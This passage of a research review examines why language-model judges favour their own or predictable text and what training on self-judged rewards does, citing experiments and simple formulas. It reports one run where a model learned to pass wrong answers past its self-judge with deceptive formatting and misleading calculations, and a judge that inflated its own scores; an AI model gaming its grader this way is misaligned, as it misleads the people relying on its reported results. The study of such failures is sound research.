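Model-written text seems to be predictable to models other than its author. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite personal narratives and used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure perplexity before and after. Average perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Familiarity can explain self-preference only if a judge's own text is even more predictable to it than other models' text. Wataoka and colleagues found such a gap for individual models, and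 Awuni and colleagues found one for model families.

### Comparing equally predictable text

Predictability seems to explain part, but not all, of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues tested this with a statistical model of judges' choices. Without likelihood in the model, the odds that a judge supported an answer were about 35% higher if the answer came from the judge's own family (a coefficient of 0.299). When they added the difference in likelihood between the two answers, the figure fell to about 12% (0.116). The coefficient was 61% smaller but still statistically significant.

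Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove familiarity causes 61% of the preference. In this kind of statistical model, adding a variable can change another variable's coefficient even if the two have no causal link. The true share could be higher, because they measured likelihood only over the first 400 characters of each answer, and a better measure might explain more of the preference. It could also be lower, because high likelihood is a good clue that a text comes from the judge's family. Adding likelihood to the model may therefore also absorb the effects of other things the family shares, such as beliefs about the right answer.

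Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference differently. For each of nine open models, they divided all the answers into four equal groups by how predictable they were to the judge. Within each group, they calculated the ratio of the judge's errors on its own answers to its errors on unrelated models' answers. Only the most predictable group contained enough of the judges' own answers to give a usable result. In the third group on LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio was 17.6, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 44.

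They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer and calculated separate ratios for the answers it correctly claimed and those it failed to claim.

| Benchmark | Ratio in the most predictable group (95% range) | Ratio for own answers that the judge recognized | Ratio for own answers that it did not recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 | 0.78 |
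| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, the judges still wrongly passed their own programs about one and a half times as often as other models' programs, even though they found all the programs highly predictable. But a quarter of all answers is a wide group, and the judge's own answers may have been the most predictable in it. On the other two benchmarks, little or no self-preference remained.

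The recognition results may be weaker evidence for the rival hypothesis than they seem, even though on LiveCodeBench the judges favoured only the programs they recognized. A judge may claim an answer as its own because it thinks the answer is correct, as Mahbub and Feng suspected in their own experiments. The programs it passed would then also be the ones it "recognized".

Length was another strong predictor on LiveCodeBench. Across all 12 judges, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer answers are harder to evaluate, an explanation that has little to do with familiarity or recognition.

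#### Answers in different languages

If judges simply chose the more predictable text, perplexity should predict most of their choices. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. The judge chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language, with instructions to ignore the language.

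Most judges leaned towards the English answer when the question was in English. Models usually find English the easiest language to predict, which may partly explain this preference. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in preference that perplexity accounts for, roughly 9% to 16%. Zhou and colleagues' statistical model predicted preferences better when they added the language to it, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

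This test usefully measures perplexity only over the part of each answer that carries the content. But GPT-4.1 first had to rewrite the answers in the judge's usual style, and Zhou and colleagues could not check every rewrite by hand. Errors in the rewrites would make the correlation look weaker than it is. The judge had written neither answer, so the result puts a limit on how much perplexity affects judgments in general but does not directly test self-preference.

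### Why correlations cannot settle the question

Judges may prefer predictable text because it is better. A model that has learned many facts should find a true statement less surprising than a false one, so preferring the more predictable statement can reflect what the model knows. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* relies on this when it tests models on pairs of scientific abstracts, one original and one altered, and counts the version a model finds less surprising as its choice.

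Comparing judges with people helps, since people should also prefer better answers. But people make mistakes when they vote, which weakens the link between their choices and quality. Suppose the more predictable answer is better in 70% of pairs, and people pick the better answer 80% of the time. They will choose the predictable one in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of pairs, while a perfect judge will choose it in 70%, so the perfect judge would seem biased towards predictable text. This explanation is more plausible for the Llama 3 results than for those of the small open models of 2023, which were probably less accurate than the voters.

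The correlation can also arise because training shapes both how a model writes and what it rates as a good answer. If a model learned from thousands of examples that a careful answer begins with a caveat, it will find such openings predictable and also rate them highly. Making a particular answer more or less predictable might then not change its score. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may similarly have favoured answers that followed its own policies, such as stating its limitations first.

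Chen, Wang and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes a text, in the raw and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, both used as judges. Each version gave its own answers more attention than the other version gave them. This shows that the models process their own text differently, but not that the extra attention raises the score.

### Changing the text while keeping the content

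To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to vary how predictable a text is without changing its meaning. The experiments on hiding authorship come closest, although researchers designed them for other purposes and did not report how the changes affected perplexity. The familiarity explanation implies a clear result for each experiment.

| Change | Expected result if judges favour familiar text | Actual result |
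|---|---|---|
| Replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms | Less self-preference | Less self-preference |
| Have a third model rewrite both answers in one style | Less self-preference | Less, but not zero |
| Have the judge paraphrase the rival's answer | Less self-preference | More self-preference |
| Change only the stated author | No change | Higher scores for text labelled as the judge's own |

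The synonym experiment fits the familiarity explanation particularly well. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from programs that detect model-written text by making small changes to it and measuring how much a model's perplexity rises. A sharp rise suggests that the model wrote the text. Swapping two words should therefore make an answer less predictable mainly to the model that wrote it, which would explain why judges that had written neither answer reacted much less.

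The rewriting results fit this explanation too, though they leave much unexplained. Chen, Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite answers by two Qwen 2.5 models in a humorous style. This reduced how much the 72B model overrated itself from 2.0 to 1.2 points, and the 7B model from 8.4 to 5.9. To check that the content had survived, they compared numerical representations of a set of answers before and after rewriting. These largely overlapped, but the comparison could easily miss a changed fact or a lost detail.

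The paraphrasing result is the hardest to reconcile with familiarity, because paraphrasing should have made the rival's answer more predictable to the judge, and the judge should then have favoured it more. The paraphrase may still be hard to predict because it reaches a conclusion the judge did not expect. But if disagreement counts as unfamiliarity, the familiarity explanation is hard to distinguish from the simpler idea that judges favour answers they agree with.

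In the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, scores changed while the text stayed the same, so familiar wording can't have caused the change. The experiment doesn't rule out that familiarity affects scores when the text is unlabelled, as it is in most grading.

### How much familiarity explains

Familiar wording probably causes part of the preference that judges show when nobody tells them the author. The synonym and rewriting experiments support this, as does the strong link in the four-family panel. The 61% from that panel is the most direct estimate, but it concerns families and is not a causal share. The evidence doesn't support any particular percentage for self-preference itself. Familiarity is unlikely to be the only cause, given the paraphrasing result and the bias that remained among highly predictable programs.

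Pombal and colleagues found by far the highest self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench for GPT-5, but they ran their perplexity test only on open models because it requires access to a model's probabilities. OpenAI could run the same test on GPT-5.

Awuni and colleagues call for an experiment that varies predictability while keeping quality fixed. Researchers could write two versions of an answer that people consider equally good, one more predictable to a Qwen judge and the other more predictable to a Llama judge. If predictability matters, each judge should prefer the version it finds more predictable. Any remaining difference in quality would push both judges toward the same version, so it could not explain why they disagreed.

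Until someone runs such a test, developers should be cautious about correcting for perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight in a committee when it finds an answer very predictable. That would reduce a bias towards familiar wording, but it could also discount the judge's vote when the answer is predictable because the judge has learned the right answer. A safer method is to show the judge examples it would misjudge, with the correct human scores. In the likelihood-bias study, eight such examples reduced Llama 2's overall correlation on the data-description task from 0.17 to 0.02, compared with eight random examples. GPT-3.5's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32, but the correlation between its scores and people's rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Developers can use this method without knowing why the judge makes these mistakes, but they need human scores for similar texts.

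## What theory says a self-judged reward will teach

If judges score text higher because they find it predictable, training on those scores partly rewards the model for being predictable to the judge.

### A preference that becomes an exponent

Training on a reward usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the old model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the known solution to this trade-off:

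new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the average reward minus the penalty as β log Z minus β times a second KL divergence, between the new model and the formula's right-hand side. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match.

Now suppose the judge's reward has two parts:

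reward = quality + λ × log(old probability)

Quality here means quality as far as the judge can detect it, and λ is the strength of the judge's taste for predictable text. Putting this reward into the formula gives:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + λ/β) × exp(quality/β)

The taste has become an exponent. If λ/β is 1 and the judge detects no difference in quality, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. For a question with three possible answers, the result looks like this:

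| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 |

If the first answer is right, accuracy rises from 50% to 87% in two rounds, but if the second is right, it falls from 30% to 11%. The judge's reward looks equally good in both cases.

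The table assumes that the updated model becomes both the next judge and the next reference for the drift penalty. If the original model kept both roles, the probabilities would stop at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. When each updated model takes over both roles, even a weak preference compounds. With λ/β at 0.1, seven or eight rounds have about the same effect as one round at 1. Real training runs for a limited number of steps and seldom reaches the exact solution, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its speed.

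Self-preference does no harm in a closed loop, where the model judges only its own answers, if it raises every score equally. If the judge adds half a point to everything it wrote, all the answers get the half point, and the trained model comes out the same as without it. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any bonus that depends only on the question. A fixed pass mark is an exception, because the half point would let more wrong answers through. Self-preference can also change the trained model if the judge favours some of its own answers over others, such as the most typical ones.

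### How strong the quality signal must be

A judge that can detect quality may overcome its bias toward likely answers. Suppose the second answer is the right one. Its odds relative to the first start at 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, and the bias squares them, which lowers them to 0.36. For the second answer to be ahead after one round, the quality signal must multiply its odds by more than 1/0.36 ≈ 2.78. Without the bias, any factor above 1/0.60 ≈ 1.67 would be enough.

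A weaker signal can still lead the model to the right answer over several rounds. If the factor is 2, the odds of the right answer rise from 0.60 to 0.72, 1.04 and 2.15. If it is 1.5, they fall to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.29, and continue toward zero. The threshold is 1.67, where the judge's total reward is the same for both answers. Two judges of nearly equal skill can therefore lead the same model to opposite answers. If the judge didn't favor predictable text, any factor above 1 would eventually lead the model to the right answer.

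### Improvement without new information

Developers report real gains from training a model on its own judgments, even though this gives the model no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gains as "sharpening". They propose that a model can encode a good answer but seldom write it, because it writes one token at a time.

In an invented example, a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Four continuations are equally likely after A, so each complete answer has a 15% probability. After B, one continuation has a 90% probability, so that complete answer has a 36% probability. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and so never produces the most likely complete answer, which starts with B. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and rescaling them to sum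 to 100% raises that answer from 36% to 59%, which also makes B the most likely first token.

Huang and colleagues prove that if the most likely complete answer has more than half the probability, choosing the most likely token at each step always finds it. Otherwise, finding it can be very hard, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, so training a model on answers it gives high probability can avoid a search that would otherwise be needed for every question. In their main analysis, the reward is the log-probability under the original model, so λ is 1, there is no quality term and the exponent is 1 + 1/β.

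The model must also sometimes write the most likely answer, or a sampling method will never find it. If that answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, finding it takes about 1,000 samples on average. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow with the average of 1/(probability of the most likely answer).

The most likely answer isn't necessarily the right one. To see how often it was, the researchers drew 50 answers per question from several models and kept the most likely of each 50. This beat ordinary random sampling for every combination of model and task, and it often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. The method sometimes failed when the model was weak. It also hurt GPT-3.5 on school maths, because short answers tend to have higher probabilities and the selected answers left out useful working.

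They then trained some models on their own most likely answers. Phi-3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved its accuracy by 19% on hard maths problems but by only 2% on school maths, compared with the original model choosing the most likely token each time. These are relative gains measured at the best point in each training run, so they are somewhat larger than a developer should expect.

### Confident or correct

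In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study repeated rounds of training in which each new model's log-probabilities become the reward for the next round. They prove that with enough samples per round, the final model puts nearly all its probability on one answer to almost every question. The influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds, which they describe as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

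The theorem doesn't support that description, because the answer it refers to is the final model's own most likely answer, and the proof doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct. A poor starting model here means an unsure one, again measured by the average of 1/(probability of the most likely answer). In the three-answer example, this number falls from 2.00 to 1.52 and then 1.16, whether or not the first answer is right. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 never changes their order, so without a quality signal the starting model alone determines which answer ends up most likely.

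Majority voting also trains a model to favor the answers it already prefers. The model answers a question many times and earns a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. If each round of training doubles the odds of that answer, its probability rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and then 89%. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the probability approaches 100% as long as the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable. They extend the argument to several other rewards based on a model's confidence.

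He and colleagues checked this by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confident answers. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

The formula treats each question separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training that reinforces a mistake on one question can help with another. The researchers trained the model on six problems, again separately, for which the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on the same two other problems. The model had also learned to answer those two correctly when it trained on them directly, so they may have been easy to correct.

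### When checking is easier than answering

A self-judge does better than raw confidence if it can check an answer it could not reliably produce. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability as the "generation-verification gap". In the simplest version, the judge discards some of the model's answers:

gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

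Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the judge keeps 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 it keeps, 60% are right, compared with 40% of the original 100, so the gap is 20 points. A judge that kept half the right answers and half the wrong ones would have a gap of zero. Rejecting more answers would not raise the gap unless the judge rejected wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

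Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question and had each model judge its own. For two sizes of Qwen 2, the results depended heavily on the task.

| Task and model | Accuracy of all answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Trivia, 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Small sudoku puzzles, 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Small sudoku puzzles, 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that does not know the fact gains nothing from checking its own answer. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, but only the largest models benefited from checking their own solutions. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning needed even to check a grid.

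The gap also depends on which model wrote the answers. With the same judge, it shrank as that model became more capable, because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot. This is awkward for self-judged training, which is supposed to keep working as the model improves. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. After training, the model was less likely to get a question right at least once in many attempts, perhaps because the judge had failed to recognise rare correct answers.

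In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe this levelling off with two equations. The model's ordinary answers improve at a rate that depends on how far they lag behind the answers it selects as best, and the selected answers improve more slowly, so the gap closes exponentially. Suppose the ordinary answers start at 10 and the selected ones at 6, on a scale where lower is better. If the ordinary answers improve twice as fast, both end at 2 in the simplest version of the equations.

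The equations fit the training curves well, but the scale measures the model's uncertainty about its answers. A model that was becoming confident in wrong answers could produce the same curves, so an audit has to compare the judge's acceptance rate with a hidden answer key.

He et al. compared rewards based on confidence and checking, using a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Two small Qwen3 models learned more from their own yes/no checks than from a reward for confidence. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered and true performance kept rising. Arithmetic is a favourable case, and a judge's general taste has more influence on open-ended writing.

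### Why a probability can serve as a grade

The formula for the new probabilities also works in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it drops out when we compare two answers. The remainder is called DPO's implicit reward. Suppose training raises one answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.06 and another's from 0.30 to 0.33. The first gets an implicit reward of β × 1.10 and the second only β × 0.10, although the second is still much more likely. The implicit reward therefore measures how much training changed an answer's probability relative to its starting value, rather than how likely the model is to write that answer.

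*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses this grade to choose answers for further training, so it needs no separate judge. But the grade contains any bias in the original preferences. In the three-answer example, the first round multiplies the probabilities by 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53. The implicit reward therefore ranks the first answer highest only because it was the most likely at the start. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) adds that the quality of the grade depends on how well the language model generates text.

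The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes an argument for using the probabilities of a model that has had no preference training. If the training text came from experts who nearly always chose the best next token, a model that predicts their choices has also learned how good each choice is. One can then recover a reward from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

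The assumption about experts is the weak point, because much of the text that models learn from is ordinary writing, in which a stock phrase can be more common than a good one. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls the resulting problem "triviality bias". Even when the grader has trained on high-quality examples, a reward equal to log-probability is highest for the most likely next token, however dull. The proposed correction also uses the probabilities from a second, generalist model.

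### Performative prediction and active inference

Some predictions change the thing they predict, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers to another road. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that a stable model need not be the best one available, because another model might have a lower error on the data it would itself produce. Self-judged training can reach a similar stable point, where the model always gives one answer and grades that answer highest. A stable traffic forecast accounts for the changes it causes in the traffic. The analogy fails for correctness, because a judge's verdict changes which answers the model writes but not which answer to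 a maths problem is right.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes two ways for an organism to reduce surprise. According to *Hybrid Active Inference* (2018), perception adapts the organism's predictions, and action changes what its senses take in. Self-judged training resembles action, because the model comes to write more of what it already expected. In the three-answer example, its uncertainty falls from the equivalent of 2.8 equally likely answers to 2.3 and then 1.6. An animal that walks towards a fire expecting warmth can find that the fire is out, but a model that reads only its own text gets no such correction. Another difference is that the training procedure makes the change, so the model need not be seeking out predictable text. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models otherwise fit the theory but lack a tight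 loop between acting and observing the results. If that loop closes, they expect that models might develop a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. That claim goes far beyond what the reward formula implies.

### How much outside data a loop needs

Correct answers from outside the loop can counteract the drift. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes earlier results showing that retraining a generative model on its own data stabilizes if the share of generated data is small enough. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) finds that even a small, constant share of real data is enough in the ideal case of unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. In that case, retraining with no real data leaves the model unchanged. If 10% of each round's data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the distance from the real distribution shrinks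 by a tenth each round, and about a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds.

Hardt's calculation assumes that nobody selects among the model's answers, and its guarantee can fail when a judge favors likely ones. Suppose the second answer in the example is right, and each round's training data consists of 10% correct answers and 90% model answers after the judge has squared their probabilities. The right answer rises briefly from 30% to 31%, then falls and settles at about 11%. With 20% correct answers, it becomes the most likely answer in the third round and then approaches 100%. These percentages apply only to the invented example, but they show that an amount of real data that would correct the model without selection can fail to do so when a biased judge selects the rest of the training data.

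## Training runs rewarded by the model's own verdict or confidence

Researchers can't tell from a model's own scores whether self-judged training has improved it, so they have used other language models, people and answer keys to evaluate the trained model. These evaluations don't always give the same result.

### Self-rewarding training by three different measures

Yuan and colleagues count the initial training on human-written examples as the first of their three iterations, so only two rounds of DPO used the model's own scores.

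| Test | Who or what decides | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| School maths, GSM8K | Answer key | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| School science, ARC-Challenge | Answer key | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Factual questions, Natural Questions | Answer key | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| General knowledge, MMLU | Answer key | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
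| Agreement with human rankings when judging | People | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged the model the winner twice as often after two rounds. But the model's answers had also become more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped it win. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, compared two versions of a model that differed only in how strongly the last round of training favoured short answers. The version with 12% shorter answers won 32.0% of its comparisons, while the other won 36.1%. After adjusting for length, the version with shorter answers had a slightly higher win rate.

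Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later models more often. This makes it less likely that the gain was only a quirk of GPT-4, but the sample was small and people may also like longer answers.

Scores fell in both rounds on four of the five answer-key benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues report in detail, by 2 to 4 points in total, and stayed level on the fifth, MMLU. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts had little to do with the skills these benchmarks test. The model may still have become better at writing helpful answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on maths, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

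The model's agreement with human rankings rose by 3 points over the two rounds. It had already risen by nearly 14 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%, when the researchers expanded the initial training with examples of judgments that matched human rankings. People wrote the ranked answers, so the test does not show whether the model became better at ranking its own.

Yuan and colleagues also relied on judgments from outside the model being trained. They chose the scoring prompt after finding that another one agreed with human rankings only 26.6% of the time. During each DPO round, they had Claude 2 compare successive versions of the model and used the results to decide when to stop, which gave some protection against training for too long.

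### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that self-rewarding training levels off because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. In its experiments, Llama 3 8B wrote answers, judged them, and also acted as a "meta-judge" of its own judgments. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and graded each one eleven times. It then took the answer whose grades varied most, compared the judgments of that answer in pairs, and chose the one it considered more accurate in each pair. DPO trained the model on the preferred judgments as well as the preferred answers.

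The researchers also changed how they paired the answers, choosing the shortest answer among those close to the highest score and rejecting the longest among those close to the lowest. This kept the average length at about 2,000 characters. GPT-4 again judged the answers, and the result was a win rate adjusted for length.

| Training | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
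| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| The same with a meta-judge | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The meta-judge added 4 points by the fourth round. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions that GPT-4 also judged, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

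It is unclear whether the model became a better judge. The test used 170 pairs of answers on which GPT-4 had given the same verdict whichever answer came first. The original model agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0% of them and the final model on 57.4%; guessing would give 50%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last.

The judge also began giving higher scores. After one round of training, the meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%. After two rounds, the judge's average score for the same set of answers, all written by the original model, had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, so the model's own scores would have shown a large improvement even though the answers had not changed. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first. In rounds three and four, the researchers trained the model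 only on answers.

### Checking each round against the last

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, worked with two models of about 7 billion parameters, which gave unreliable grades when asked for a score. They ranked answers by DPO's implicit reward instead. To avoid learning from doubtful rankings, they had the current model and the previous round's model each rank the same five answers to every prompt. The consistency rate C is the share of pairs of answers that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. It determines how much the new model learns from each chosen and rejected answer:

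loss = C × (DPO loss for the pair) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss for the pair with the labels swapped)

If the two models agree on 80% of pairs, C is 0.8 and the model learns mostly from the labels as they stand. If they agree on half, the two terms have equal weight and push the model towards treating both answers alike.

The researchers measured the results against answer keys on five benchmarks covering science, social situations and maths. For comparison, they also trained models on rankings from an outside reward model, which they improved using the benchmarks' correct answers.

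| Model and source of the rankings | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, own rewards | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 2, own rewards with the consistency check | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama 2, outside reward model and correct answers | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3, own rewards | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3, own rewards with the consistency check | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
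| Llama 3, outside reward model and correct answers | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

Without the check, Llama 2 lost 9 points in two rounds. This does not contradict the results of Yuan and colleagues, who used a different method, but it shows that a weak model can get much worse by training on its own rankings. Even with Llama 3, successive models in the unchecked run agreed on only 39% and then 46% of pairs, less than chance.

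The check prevented the decline, but it raised Llama 2's score by only about 1 point, while the outside rankings raised it by 10. Checking consistency can expose random errors but not a bias that both models share. If every round's model favours long answers, the rankings will agree and C will be high.

### Verdicts of right or wrong

In maths, a judge can mark an answer right or wrong. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy of itself as the judge. The copy stayed fixed during training and saw only the question and the final answer. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model answers a question several times and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

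The first experiments used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and a program checked the real results. With three of the four judging prompts tested, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20%, as much as when the program supplied the reward.

The successful run used no correct answers to compute its rewards, but the researchers relied on a checker when revising the prompt. They wanted the judge to accept fewer wrong answers, and they could count those only because the checker was reliable. On a task without a reliable checker, they might not have been able to tell that the fourth prompt was better than the first.

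A judge can make some mistakes and still be useful. On simple integrals, the judge rejected about 10% of right answers and accepted about 10% of wrong ones. The original model got 54% right once the researchers allowed for formatting errors. At those rates, the judge would accept about 49 right answers and 5 wrong ones out of every 100 answers, so over 90% of the rewards would go to right answers. The model improved, although the judge gradually accepted more of the wrong answers.

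Finally, the model made up its own practice integrals, solved them and marked them. The researchers then tested it on the 20-question qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee and marked its final answers by hand. The model scored 43%, 8% better than before and slightly above GPT-4o's 42%. Each question is worth 5 percentage points, so the lead over GPT-4o means little. The score then stopped rising, probably because the judge could not improve.

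With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger version of Qwen rose from 50% to 67% on the exam and was still improving when the researchers stopped the training to save money. This model would have outscored GPT-4o on the exam even before the training, so a judge can help a model that solves problems better than the judge does.

### Agreement as a reward

A model can also train without giving any verdicts. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 64 times and rewarded answers that matched the most common one. The models trained on the test questions, but the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. The tests included AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

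| Model | MATH-500, before and after | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7%, 83.4% | 12.9%, 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.8%, 83.2% | 7.9%, 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6%, 63.7% | 4.6%, 10.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 52.4%, 57.8% | 1.3%, 3.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 40.8%, 51.0% | 0.8%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 89.6%, 90.9% | 51.7%, 69.2% |

Trained without the correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well on MATH-500 as when it trained on the same questions with them. Training also did more than make the models confident in their initial answers. On another set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority votes before training. The model could not have exceeded the accuracy of those votes if each question's most common answer had only become more common. Many of those answers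 must have changed from wrong to right, presumably because practice on some questions helped with others.

Zuo and colleagues also tried to explain why the method worked on AIME 2024, where the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start. They found that 92% of the rewards were still correct, because most answers were wrong and also differed from the most common one. Suppose the right answer is 5, and a model answers "7" three times and gives seven other wrong answers once each. Those seven correctly get a reward of zero, so 70% of the rewards are correct. But only the wrong 7s are rewarded, so training makes 7 more likely. A high share of correct rewards therefore can't explain the improvement by itself; the most common answer must also be right on enough questions.

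The gains were smaller on harder questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and by 17 on the hardest. Some runs on AIME 2024 failed altogether because of unsuitable training settings.

### Confidence as a reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used only the model's confidence, which they measured as "self-certainty". For each token in an answer, it compares the model's probabilities for all possible tokens with an even spread:

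self-certainty at one token = −(1/V) × sum of ln(V × p)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p is the probability of each one, and the reward is the average over the answer. Others have rewarded low entropy instead, where entropy is −(sum of p × ln p). A hypothetical vocabulary of two tokens illustrates both measures.

| Probabilities of the two tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
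| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.61 | 0.06 |

Both measures reward a model for being confident in its next token, and neither takes into account whether the answer is right. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on 7,500 maths problems in separate runs, using self-certainty, majority votes or an answer key as the reward. They measured the results with answer keys and program tests.

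| Reward for Qwen 2.5 3B | School maths, GSM8K | MATH500 | Programming, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding the model for self-certainty worked almost as well on maths as rewarding it for matching the answer key, and worked better on programming, which the model had not practised. The researchers think this is because self-certainty rewards the whole line of reasoning instead of only the final answer. The trained model often reasoned in ordinary language before writing any code.

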